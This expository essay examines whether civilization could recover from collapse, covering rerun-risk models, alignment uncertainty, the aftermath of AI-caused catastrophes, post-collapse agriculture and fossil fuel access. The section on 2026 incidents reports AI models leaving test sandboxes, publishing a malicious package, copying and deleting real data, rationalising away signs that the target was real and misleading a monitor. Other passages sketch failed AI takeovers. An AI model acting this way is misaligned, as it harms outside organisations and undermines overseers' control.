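MacAskill also points to Hiroshima, which had about 357,000 people ten years after the atomic bomb, more than before the bombing. That is impressive evidence that people can rebuild a city quickly, but Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to supply it.

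The argument depends more on the knowledge that survivors would inherit, and on this point MacAskill's estimate is not independent of Rodriguez's. The Forethought Foundation funded her research, MacAskill guided the larger project it was part of, and Wiblin described her as a major contributor to MacAskill's book. She in turn drew heavily on conversations with Dartnell and Belfield. Two high estimates from this group are therefore closer to one independent opinion than to two.

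*Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, complains that writers on these questions rarely define recovery. In a comment, its author adds that people who study existential risk tend to treat recovery as trivial on long timescales "without much argument", even though many who have looked into it think it could be very hard. The complaint about definitions applies to Rodriguez's calculation. She wants to know when people would regain today's technology, but her waiting time ends when industry begins again. Adding the centuries after that would hardly change her percentages if survivors were sure to regain the rest of today's technology. But they would still have to get from the first steam engines to modern power grids and computer chips, which take far more energy and many more kinds of material.

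## The case that recovery would not end the danger

If survivors rebuilt power grids and computer chips, they could also build nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI, any of which might ruin them again. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, listed recurrent collapse as one of four families of scenarios for humanity's future, along with extinction, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition.

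Longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority, have usually expected a single "time of perils", a period in which a civilization can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so. On this view, people who get through it once are safe, and a collapse followed by recovery changes little over millions of years. MacAskill argued in late 2025 that people might have to get through it more than once.

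### Building superintelligence again

MacAskill's argument starts with a scenario in which engineers have built superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. They have also solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend, so the worst seems to be over. Then a war or a pandemic destroys the machines and the factories that made their chips, and kills most of the people who understood the machines.

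MacAskill calls a collapse a catastrophic setback if it returns civilization to the technology of at least 100 years earlier. The survivors' descendants would have to build and align advanced AI again, and they might fail. The extra existential risk from going through the time of perils again is called rerun risk, or Sisyphus risk.

AI could cause the setback. In one of MacAskill's examples, a group of AI systems tries to seize power and people defeat it, but the fight destroys the power grid or sets off a nuclear war. In a slower example, a series of close calls frightens people into banning advanced AI while birth rates keep falling. Key industries close one by one, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in states that can no longer make advanced chips. Eventually the population recovers, and someone builds AI again.

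If the collapse comes before anyone has built superintelligence, it delays the first attempt at alignment without requiring a second. Survivors of an AI-enabled pandemic in the next few years, for example, would still face superintelligence only once, but they would have to live through the nuclear and biological dangers of recent decades again.

The 100-year threshold is rough. Readers who commented on MacAskill's draft pointed out that losing ten years could be enough if it wiped out the only aligned systems. A much larger loss might matter less if some of them kept running. For the risk from AI, the better test is whether survivors still have an aligned superintelligence or can quickly make one.

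### How much the reruns add

MacAskill's model needs two numbers. The first, p, is the chance that a run through the time of perils ends in existential catastrophe. The second, q, is the chance of a catastrophic setback in a run that avoids one. Each run then has three possible endings:

- Existential catastrophe, with probability p.
- A setback followed by another run, with probability (1 − p)q.
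- Lasting safety, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

Let E be the chance that an existential catastrophe happens eventually. After a setback, people are back at the start and face the same E again, so:

E = p + (1 − p)q × E

Collecting the E terms on one side gives:

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, the chance that a run ends in a setback is 9%, and E is 0.10 ÷ 0.91, or about 11%. Reruns add only about one percentage point. Almost all of that comes from the first rerun, since the chance of two setbacks in a row is under 1%.

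| Risk per run (p) | E if q is 10% | E if q is 50% | E if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 25% | 27% | 40% | 77% |

Reruns add a lot of risk if setbacks are common. If the chance of a setback, q, is 50%, reruns almost double a small risk of catastrophe. As q approaches 100%, eventual catastrophe becomes nearly certain, because people keep trying until one run ends in catastrophe.

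They also matter more if later runs are more dangerous than the first. Writing p₁ for the risk in the first run and p₂ for the risk in a single rerun, the added risk is:

(1 − p₁) × q × p₂

In MacAskill's example, the first run has a 5% risk, a rerun has a 20% risk, and the chance of a setback is 10%. Reruns then add about 2 percentage points, or about 40% of the original risk. He thinks later runs would probably be more dangerous because he believes today's society is handling AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. A rebuilt society would more likely be average. It might also have worse government and fewer resources, or inherit dangerous technology without the habits that kept it under control.

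The view that a rerun would be riskier is a guess about a civilization nobody has seen. It is only as strong as the claim that the present civilization is doing unusually well, and MacAskill bases that claim on a general impression, not a measurement.

His model also assumes that people recover from every setback. If they instead recover 95% of the time, roughly his own estimate, and a failure to recover counts as an existential catastrophe, E rises only from 11.0% to 11.4% with p and q at 10%, because setbacks are rare.

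The chance of eventually reaching safety is much lower for people who have already suffered a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that any such probability must state the event it starts from. Given a collapse, the chance of both recovering and eventually reaching safety is 84% if each later run carries a 10% risk and 74% if each carries a 20% risk. Someone who is 95% sure that survivors would rebuild industry should therefore be noticeably less sure that they would eventually reach safety.

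All these figures depend on there being a safe state to reach, by which MacAskill means a stable, aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global government. Without something like that, recovery only delays an existential catastrophe. A civilization with a constant existential risk of 1% per century has a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because if the danger persists, people who avoid one disaster are still exposed to the next.

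### When each attempt takes longer

In MacAskill's formula, every run through the time of perils is equally hard. Arepo, a writer on the EA Forum, thinks each run would be harder than the last because earlier civilizations would have used up the best resources.

Arepo first built this idea into a set of Markov chains, which are models that move between a fixed number of states with set probabilities for each move. The states include extinction, pre-industrial society, industrial society, the time of perils, settlements on several planets, and settlements around other stars, which count as success. The simplest version uses the same probabilities however many times civilization has collapsed, while a second lets them get worse with each collapse. The most detailed one also follows progress year by year within the time of perils, so it can account for the harm of losing even a decade.

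Arepo published calculators for the simplest and most detailed versions and filled them in with several sets of guesses. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, supplied another set.

| Set of guesses | Chance of success from today | After a fall to pre-industrial technology | After a fall to early industrial technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple version | 52% | 23% | 27% |
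| Arepo, detailed version, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 25% |
| Denkenberger, detailed version | 62% | 45% | 57% |
| Arepo, detailed version, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 69% |

In these estimates, a fall to pre-industrial technology does between about a sixth and a little over half as much damage to humanity's prospects as extinction. Arepo acknowledges that the inputs are guesses and said the pessimistic set was closer to a best guess. The calculators do not treat AI as a separate danger. Arepo also thought that a civilization that had built human-level AI and survived would face much less risk from AI in later runs, nearly the opposite of MacAskill's view.

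In 2025 Arepo reduced the argument to a single formula. For the kth civilization, counting the present one as the first:

chance of success = (1 − r)^(N × f^(k − 1))

Here r is the yearly risk of a collapse during the time of perils, and N is the number of years the first civilization needs to get through it. The friction, f, is how many times longer each civilization takes than the one before. Success means getting through the time of perils without a collapse.

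Arepo explains friction with a civilization that lives on apples from a very tall tree. If the first civilization picks everything within 100 metres of the ground and the friction is 2, the second has to reach 300 metres and the third 700. Longer ladders help, but each later civilization starts with short ones and finds the lower branches bare.

Arepo's most favourable inputs for the first civilization are a yearly risk of 0.1% and a time of perils lasting 120 years. That period began in about 1945, with the first nuclear bombs, so 40 years remained in 2025. The chance of surviving those 40 years is 0.999^40, or 96%. A second civilization with a friction of 16 would take 16 times as long to get through its time of perils, or 1,920 years, and at the same yearly risk its chance of surviving would be 0.999^1,920, or 15%.

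Some of that drop is unrelated to depletion, because the second civilization would have to start from the beginning and get through the 80 years that people have already survived. With no friction (f = 1), its chance would be 0.999^120, or 89%. Friction accounts for the rest of the drop, from 89% to 15%.

| Friction | Dangerous years for the second civilization | Its chance at 0.1% yearly risk | Its chance at 0.3% yearly risk | Chance that it or any later one succeeds, at 0.1% |
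|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 89% | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 60% | over 99% |
| 4 | 480 | 62% | 24% | 67% |
| 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 0.3% | 15% |

The last column adds up the chances of every later civilization, on the generous assumption that people always recover from a collapse. Low friction then hardly matters, because failed attempts are followed by others that still have a fair chance. High friction is close to fatal, because the third civilization would have to survive more than 30,000 dangerous years. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the friction, f, which nobody has measured. Arepo chose 1.4, 4 and 16 partly by comparing the energy return of different fuels, and thinks the true figure could be higher than 16. A friction of 1.4 represents a world with one moderate shortage, such as costlier energy. A friction of 16 might describe a world that ran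 mostly on solar power with no gains in efficiency, or one where several shortages made each other worse.

The yearly risk is uncertain too. Arepo took 0.1% and 0.3% from published forecasts, and a third figure of 1.6% from Cold War near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. During the same crisis, Vasily Arkhipov was the only one of three senior officers on a Soviet submarine to oppose firing a nuclear weapon. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Arepo gave each event rough odds:

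- A two-thirds chance of getting through the Cuban crisis.
- A 70% chance that at least one of the three submarine officers would refuse.
- A 75% chance that a false alarm like Petrov's would not lead to a launch.

Multiplying these gives a 35% chance of avoiding nuclear war over 80 years, or a risk of about 1.3% a year. Arepo raised this to 1.6% to allow for other dangers. The estimate probably counts some of the risk twice, because the submarine was part of the crisis Kennedy was judging. It also treats any nuclear war as a collapse. But at 1.6% a year, even a second civilization with no friction would have only a 14% chance.

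The model's weakest point is how it combines friction with risk. Friction increases the risk only if it lengthens the period in which people already have the means to destroy themselves. If scarce coal and copper delay the steam engine by 2,000 years, the delay does not add to the risk, because people do not yet have those means. One reader made a related objection to the apple tree analogy, that the missing lower apples make the ladders hard to rebuild but stop mattering once people have rebuilt them.

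The danger to a slower civilization also depends on whether risk comes with each year or with each step of progress. Nuclear missiles threaten people every year they stand ready, so a slower civilization faces more risk from them. Building the first superintelligence is more like a single step. If a civilization progresses 16 times more slowly and its yearly risk is also 16 times smaller, its chance of success stays at 89%. Arepo's formula therefore suits nuclear war better, while MacAskill's fixed risk per run suits the arrival of superintelligence better.

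### If alignment worked once

The most serious objection to MacAskill's argument came from a reader of the draft, who distinguished between risks that are a matter of chance and risks that are merely uncertain. A fair coin can land differently on each toss, but a coin with either two heads or two tails always lands the same way, even if nobody knows which kind it is. Alignment might be like the second coin, in that ordinary methods either work if engineers use enough data or never work. In that case, a civilization that had aligned one superintelligence would have learned that it could be done, and a second attempt would carry no extra risk.

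MacAskill agreed that this lowers the rerun risk from alignment. Another reader added that uncertainty is often spread over several possible levels of risk. Suppose, for example, there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and fails in 1% of attempts, and a 10% chance that it is hard and fails in 91%. The overall risk of failure is 10%. If the first attempt succeeds, alignment is probably easy, and the estimated risk of the second falls to 1.9%. With q at 10%, the first rerun then adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 0.9 if each attempt had an independent 10% risk of failure.

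After a failed AI takeover, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. Survivors would have seen an attempt at alignment fail, which would be strong evidence that the problem is hard. In the example, their estimate of the risk in the next attempt would rise from 10% to 83%. The objection therefore makes a pandemic or war after successful alignment look less worrying, but a setback caused by misaligned AI look more so.

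If the first civilization aligned its AI through special effort or luck, its success would show that the problem can be solved, but not that the next civilization would solve it. *different senses of alignment by default*, an online essay, puts slightly less than 50% on the view that alignment is solvable but needs special effort, including large research budgets, regulation and cooperation between AI laboratories. A later civilization might not make that effort. The first might also have succeeded because of lucky timing, or because its models happened to be unusually easy to align.

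MacAskill replied that people today can do nothing useful in worlds where alignment is certain to succeed or certain to fail, so they should plan for the worlds in between. That may be good advice about where to put effort, but it does not make the in-between worlds more likely. He also noted that the objection applies less to engineered pandemics, which seem closer to ordinary chance. Fifty years without the release of a deadly virus is some evidence of how careful laboratories were, but an accident could still happen.

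### More careful survivors

MacAskill accepts that a catastrophe could warn survivors and lead them to build more cautious institutions, but he doubts that the effect would last. He observes that the 1918 influenza pandemic did not leave the world well prepared for Covid-19. One reader replied that earlier pandemics probably did help, for instance with the rapid development of vaccines.

The delay would be much longer after a collapse. Rodriguez's central estimate is that industry would take between a century and several thousand years to return. By then, a warning about AI might seem as remote as a flood legend, unless people had written it down and still understood it.

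Ruins could preserve some of what people forget. Another reader expected later historians to study the lost civilization intensely, partly because anyone who learned which technologies had paid off could profit by investing in them early. Long before anyone could build human-level AI again, these historians would probably discover that the earlier civilization had built something like it. Governments would then have far more time to prepare than today's governments have had.

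The same discovery could also make things more dangerous. In the 2010s, few investors knew that training very large neural networks would pay off. Their successors would know from the start, and might race towards advanced AI much sooner and faster.

### What would be left of the research

The danger of a rerun would depend heavily on whether survivors' descendants inherited the knowledge of how to align AI. MacAskill thinks most of it would be lost unless people make special preparations to preserve it. It exists mainly as digital files, which decay without power and maintenance. Even a perfect copy of an aligned system would be useless without working chips, an operating system and many other pieces of compatible software. A society able to run it would already have rebuilt most of the computer industry.

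Much of the rest is tacit knowledge about which training methods worked and what strange behaviour in a model meant. Rodriguez is hopeful about skills such as small-scale farming because so many people have them, but few people have experience in alignment research. If 1,000 people had the crucial experience and a catastrophe killed 99% of the world's population at random, about ten of them would survive, probably on different continents and occupied with finding food.

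Some readers were more optimistic. One thought the central ideas of modern AI would fit in a small book, which people could print cheaply and store in many places. Another pointed out that digital files can outlast the hardware that stores them if people keep copying them, so a society with a few working computers could preserve its files for centuries. It might also keep a superintelligent system running for the first few decades and ask that system how to preserve itself. These proposals are plausible if some industry survives, but much less so if people return to hunting and gathering.

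Blanco and colleagues warn that survivors might not understand the stores of knowledge left for them, or know that the stores exist. They compare the problem with marking nuclear waste sites so that people thousands of years from now will understand the danger. They also note that knowing something is a bicycle is different from being able to ride it.

How much alignment knowledge survives may matter less than how much other knowledge does. Records that explained how to build powerful AI but not how to align it could be worse than no records. The reader who raised this worry was unsure about it, because people who understood how AI systems work would also find it easier to study their safety. Another reader thought the survivors' descendants could rediscover alignment. Some current alignment methods, such as training a model by rewarding the behaviour people want, are closely related to the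 methods that make models capable, so a society that reinvented capable models might soon reinvent those alignment methods too.

The value of an archive also depends on when the collapse happens. If the collapse came before anyone had aligned a superintelligence, the archive would give a second civilization a useful start on alignment but not a full solution. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers have so far met only the easy version of one of the main difficulties, in which models take on harmful personas.

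### Machines that survive

AI might also make setbacks rarer. One reader thought MacAskill's 10% was too high for a world with capable robots. Viruses cannot kill robots, which need mines and power stations but no farms, and a small number of AI systems could hold expert knowledge in nearly every field. Once such machines were common, industry might survive a pandemic that would have ended it in 2020. If this cut q from 10% to 1%, the formula's result would fall from 11.0% to 10.1%, and reruns would barely affect it.

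MacAskill replies to a stronger version of this view, which holds that superintelligence quickly leads either to lasting safety or to human extinction or disempowerment. He expects the first decades to be messier. Several governments or companies that don't trust each other might control powerful systems. AI could improve the detection of new diseases while making biological weapons cheaper. A deadly pandemic could arrive before there were enough robots to keep industry going.

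He suggests that a single, widely trusted coalition in control of the leading systems would lower the chance of a setback, because fewer powers could start a world war. A reader objected that trying to create such a coalition could cause that war, because countries with nuclear weapons might attack rather than let a rival, even a benevolent one, take permanent control.

Settlements beyond Earth could also protect civilization, but they might take a long time to become self-sufficient. One commenter on the draft estimated that energy use could double about 40 times before people needed to expand beyond the solar system. Even if it doubled every year, that would take four decades, during which a single war could still threaten most of industry.

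Robots would be least useful as insurance against collapse after a failed AI takeover. The machines that could keep factories and power stations running would be the same kind that had just attacked, and some might have taken part. Frightened survivors might well switch them all off, losing the knowledge and labour that could have prevented a collapse.

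## What different AI catastrophes would leave behind

AI could bring industry down through a failed takeover that leaves people afraid of every robot, an AI-assisted pandemic, a long failure of power grids, a war, or a breakdown in systems that people had come to rely on. Each would destroy some of what survivors need and spare the rest, so survivors would face very different conditions depending on the catastrophe.

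The table compares what five AI catastrophes would leave behind in the first few years. The entries describe typical cases, and one catastrophe could lead to another. For example, a pandemic that keeps engineers at home could also shut down the power grid.

| What is left | AI-assisted pandemic | Long failure of grids and networks | War escalated by AI | Failed AI takeover | Dependence on AI that then fails |
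|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Few and scattered | Most at first, fewer after famine | Many outside the target countries, fewer after famine | Anything from most to few | Most at first |
| Machines | Intact, but decaying without staff | Mostly intact, without power | Wrecked in target countries, short of parts elsewhere | Damaged, and hard to trust | Intact, with few people able to run them |
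| Knowledge | Books intact, most experts dead | Books and experts, but few digital files | Heavy losses in cities | Books, and digital files of doubtful safety | Books, but little practical skill |
| Farmland and climate | Plenty of good land | Good land, little fertiliser or irrigation | Years of cold and dark in the worst cases | As for grid failure or war | Little direct damage |
| Remaining adversary | Perhaps the disease | Perhaps the attackers | Perhaps enemy states | Perhaps AI systems still running | Usually none |

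### Few people, intact machines

MacAskill doubts that even the worst engineered pandemic would reach everyone. Uncontacted tribes, remote islanders, researchers in Antarctica and submarine crews might all escape it. Submarine crews can run nuclear reactors and uncontacted tribes can live without industry, but neither group could restart a steelworks.

Food would probably not be the survivors' main difficulty. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's food reserves would feed today's population for four to seven months. If nine in ten people died, they could feed the survivors for three to six years. If 99 in 100 died, much of the food would spoil before anyone could eat it. Survivors could also abandon poor land and farm only the best.

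Machines would be harder to keep running, because power stations and waterworks need staff every day. They could shut down if workers stayed away out of fear, even with most people still alive, which is why Moersdorf and colleagues count an extreme pandemic among the possible causes of a worldwide power failure. In a 2025 study, researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) found that some countries could repurpose enough air filters within a year to protect such workers, but that a fast-spreading disease would require other methods too.

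The disease might also linger. *Update on civilizational collapse research* (Ladish, 2020) includes persistent pathogens among the things that could limit a society after a collapse. If the disease did linger, survivors would have good reason to stay apart, but rebuilding industry requires them to gather, trade and specialise.

### Most people, no power

If power grids and networks failed for a long time, nearly everyone would survive the first day, but hunger would be the main danger. Moersdorf and colleagues, several of whom work at ALLFED, estimated how much less food the world would grow.

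Researchers estimated crop yields without industry using maps that divide farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across. For each cell, they had the crop yield, the climate and soil, the fertiliser, pesticide and irrigation that farmers used, and whether farmers had machinery. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the cells, checked it on the rest, and then reduced the inputs to what farmers would have without industry. They did this for wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat.

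In the first year, tractors could keep running, because the world's diesel stocks hold about a third more energy than farming uses in a year. But the fertiliser left over from normal production is only about 12% of what crops usually get, and electric irrigation pumps would stop at once. From the second year, the model assumes no diesel, artificial fertiliser or pesticide. Farmers would depend on oxen, whose manure would supply about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

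| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields would fall most where farming is most industrialized. In the later years, North America and Oceania would lose almost 48% of their yields, and parts of central Europe up to 75%. Africa would lose about 26%.

The true losses would probably be larger, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. They had no worldwide data on seed, and most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from large companies every year. If those companies stopped operating, there might not be enough traditional seed to replant all the land. An earlier estimate had yields falling by 60%, to pre-industrial levels. But even 40% of present harvests, shared evenly, would feed roughly 3 billion people, and more if people ate the grain now fed to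 animals.

Cole et al. (2016) were much more optimistic, concluding that farming and other food production without industry could feed everyone several times over. In a companion study, Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) found that people could meet nearly everyone's needs for water, shelter, health care and transport in the short and medium term. Both findings describe what is possible with good organisation, which would be scarce after a collapse.

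Smaller harvests would also reduce food trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the later-year losses to each country's exports and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. Its model reduces exports in proportion to harvests and leaves out export bans and shipping fuel shortages, either of which would reduce imports further.

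How long the power stays off may decide whether there is a famine. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) describes a model linking the grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, which was checked against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and then applied to the United States. If a cyberattack cut the power for weeks or a few months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if they shared them fairly. Famine could follow if most of the country took a year to recover from an electromagnetic pulse, the surge that a high-altitude nuclear explosion can send through electrical equipment.

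This makes spare parts very important. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that even with working factories, manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to make large power transformers, which are often custom-built. Engineers might repair damaged software before famine began, but they would struggle to replace burnt-out transformers in time. If the failure did last, many people could still survive the famine, including far more engineers than would survive a severe pandemic.

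If AI that people had long depended on failed, the timetable would be similar. The machines would be intact, but few people could run them, because skills fade when AI does the work. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions share the same models or infrastructure, they may fail at the same time. People would have a few months of food and perhaps a year of farm diesel while they relearned the work.

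People who lost the AI that ran their grid, but not the grid itself, could restart it as soon as someone knew how, which would be a large advantage over people with a ruined grid. A country that had kept some human operators in practice might restart it within weeks. But if the AI had also designed the machines, there might be no living engineer who understood them and no manual that explained them.

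### War, cold and heat

A war that AI helped to start or escalate would damage people, industry and the climate together. The direct damage to industry might be small. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) models how the effects of losing factories in the warring countries would spread through their customers and suppliers. According to ALLFED's summary of the results, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure and cut industrial output by 25%. That would be a severe depression, but most of the world's factories would still be working. Industry would end worldwide only if hunger, long blackouts or the breakdown of government added to the damage.

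A nuclear winter could cause famine. Smoke from burning cities may rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and block sunlight for years. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews the modelling. A war between India and Pakistan might produce 5 million tonnes of smoke, which would cut world harvests of the main crops by about 12% in the first year. If a war between the United States and Russia produced 150 million tonnes, about 6 billion people would die of famine.

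That figure assumes that international trade stops, that each country feeds as many people as it can at the minimum ration while everyone else starves, and that no food is wasted. It leaves out the loss of fertiliser, transport, seed and labour. Assuming that trade stops makes the estimate higher, and the other assumptions and omissions make it lower.

Scientists disagree more deeply about the smoke itself. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, contrasts the famine estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and a milder outcome. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that uncertainty accumulates at every step from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and society. Scientists have a limited understanding of how much of a modern city would burn and how fire behaves in rubble. Many earlier studies also assumed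 tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have. The largest scenario the National Academies propose for future modelling uses 2,000.

If the worst smoke estimates are right, the survivors of such a war might face the cold and the loss of industry at once. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) modelled this case in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, assuming 150 million tonnes of soot, no fertiliser and only animals to pull the ploughs. Farmers could still plant winter wheat on more than 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. The harvest would eventually cover 80% of humanity's calorie needs, but only 30% with trade gone and the working animals eating a quarter of the wheat. The lower figure is enough for about 2.5 billion people, close to the roughly 2 billion survivors that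 the famine estimate implies.

*Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that moving crops to places that suit them in the cold of a nuclear winter could roughly double world food production in the worst years.

All these estimates rely on crop models that nobody had tested in such conditions. In the first such test of staple crops, *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers with the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under tropical conditions, wheat yielded about 60% of today's world average. Under temperate conditions, its stems collapsed under their own weight, which existing models do not allow for. The researchers could still harvest some of it by hand, but a machine would have gathered much less.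 Survivors without fuel would be cutting by hand anyway, so this problem might hurt them less than a country that still had combine harvesters. The experiment used only a few pots of each crop, so its yields are rough.

Food produced without sunlight would not help small groups much. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that feeding one person on microbes grown on natural gas would take about 6% of the electricity the United States now produces per person. An industrial country could spare that, but a few hundred survivors would struggle to keep a power plant supplied with fuel and parts.

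ALLFED's researchers estimate that frost in a severe nuclear winter could reach up to 9 million kilometres of urban water pipes and cut off water to more than 2 billion people.

Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), an account of a research meeting, reports that some nuclear war scenarios are colder than the depths of the last ice age. Nobody farmed during that ice age, but it lasted for tens of thousands of years. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), by Yuning Shi and colleagues, simulates maize harvests after nuclear wars of different sizes. ScienceBlog reports that the simulated harvests fell by 7% to 80%, depending on the size of the war, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. The cold would therefore not prevent farming for good, but survivors would have to preserve seed, animals and farming skills for about a decade, which would be very hard.

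Warming from past emissions lasts much longer than a nuclear winter, so survivors would face a hotter climate once the winter ended. The amount of warming would depend on when the collapse happened. If a pandemic ended most industry in the next few years, the world would be roughly 1.5°C warmer than before the industrial revolution, and farmland would mostly be where it is now. If people burned fossil fuels for another century while coming to depend on AI, and the AI then failed, survivors might have to farm in different places, far from the cities and machines they hoped to salvage.

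### Hostile systems that outlast the fighting

Unlike an asteroid strike, a failed AI takeover might leave behind hostile systems that are still running and could try to stop people from rebuilding. These systems would need much the same things as the survivors, so a rebuilt power station could supply them and a rebuilt network could help them spread. The other adversaries in the table would hinder recovery less, because a pathogen cannot plan and an enemy state would face much the same shortages as everyone else.

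Hostile AI systems would also have trouble recovering, because computers wear out. MacAskill notes that capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. Replacing chips takes an industry with suppliers around the world. A system that had lost its human suppliers would fail over years or decades unless it had enough robots to mine, refine and manufacture replacement parts. A system with that many robots would probably not have lost the fight.

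The first few decades would be the most dangerous, because old servers would still work and restarting one might reactivate a dormant copy of the AI. Salvage would also be most valuable then, and survivors would find it hard to tell which machines were safe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that switching off a dangerous system may not be enough, because it can be hard to detect, it can be spread across many machines, and people can depend on it. A collapse would make detection harder by killing or scattering the specialists who knew what to look for.

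Survivors could rebuild electric grids, telephones and air travel without computers, since cities had all three by the 1930s, before digital computers existed. They could use simple equipment and leave salvaged computers switched off. Regaining today's technology would eventually require new chips and software, but a society that feared hidden AI systems might put off making them for generations, even if no hostile AI had survived.

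MacAskill acknowledges that aligned AI systems might help people defeat a takeover, and the same systems could then search for any remnants of the attackers. That would work only if survivors trusted the aligned systems and could keep them running.

Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely hostile systems would be to persist, but even a modest chance would make recovery less likely, as the risk of permanent stagnation does. People who remained under the control of those systems might also meet Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment.

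### The break-ins of 2026

No AI system has yet caused anything close to a collapse. The most relevant evidence comes from 2026, when models entered outside organisations' computers during safety tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the OpenAI models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

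Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organisations, and the company later found a fourth case.

In all four cases, testers had asked a model to find hidden information on a practice machine and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abandon its task. An internal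 research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on.

Anthropic first treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures, then decided the models had also been reckless and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited its record to make this harder to believe, it continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Its reasoning also misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic later tested on the record. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

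These incidents fell far short of a takeover. Each break-in involved one copy of a model working alone for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing similar or worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reported that none of the company's recent pre-release models had broken out of its own test enclosures to reach outside systems, though OpenAI's models had escaped theirs. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the four cases.

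Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to an existential catastrophe into five steps: a dangerous process must affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, cause a civilization-scale disaster, and then prevent recovery. The break-ins reached the first step, and Mythos 5's package spread only a little way. They are not evidence that a model could keep itself running for years while people tried to shut it down, as a surviving adversary would have to do.

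A leftover AI system could be dangerous without being hostile. If survivors restarted an old data centre, a model might resume the exercise it was last working on and treat their new hospital network as part of it.

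## Coal, oil and gas left within reach

Survivors with enough food and no enemies nearby would still need heat to make iron, bricks, glass and lime. Brown and Hoyle thought the coal for this would be gone. Whether they were right depends more on how much coal people could reach with picks, shovels, pumps and a crude steam engine than on how much the Earth holds.

### Why reserves are the wrong measure

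Energy agencies divide the fuel in the ground into reserves and resources. Reserves are deposits that companies can exploit at today's prices with today's technology. Resources are known deposits that nobody can exploit yet, plus deposits that geologists think may exist. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023) puts reserves at 900 billion tonnes of carbon and resources at 12,360 billion. People have released about 460 billion tonnes since the industrial revolution, which is less than 4% of the combined figure.

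Most coal, oil and gas resources will probably stay in the ground. According to Halstead, miners typically recover about 80% of the coal in surface deposits, 50% from underground seams, and perhaps 20% from narrow seams more than a kilometre down. Estimates of the carbon that people could eventually extract from all fossil fuels run from about 1,000 to 2,900 billion tonnes. Halstead has little confidence in these estimates because they rest on judgement and on knowledge of individual mines that companies and governments seldom share. Extracting much of the deepest coal would require underground gasification, in which engineers set fire to a seam and draw off the gas through wells. After more than a century of experiments, no trial has lasted longer than a few weeks, and one in Spain in 1997 ended in an explosion.

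Neither reserves nor resources match what survivors could use. Some reserves need excavators the size of a building, and Britain's coal resources include seams under the North Sea, which survivors would struggle to reach. But some seams too small to pay for a company's machinery would suit a village well.

### Digging by hand

Miners call the soil and rock on top of a seam the overburden. How much of it they must shift depends on how deep the seam lies and how thick it is. Since rock is about one and a half times as heavy as coal:

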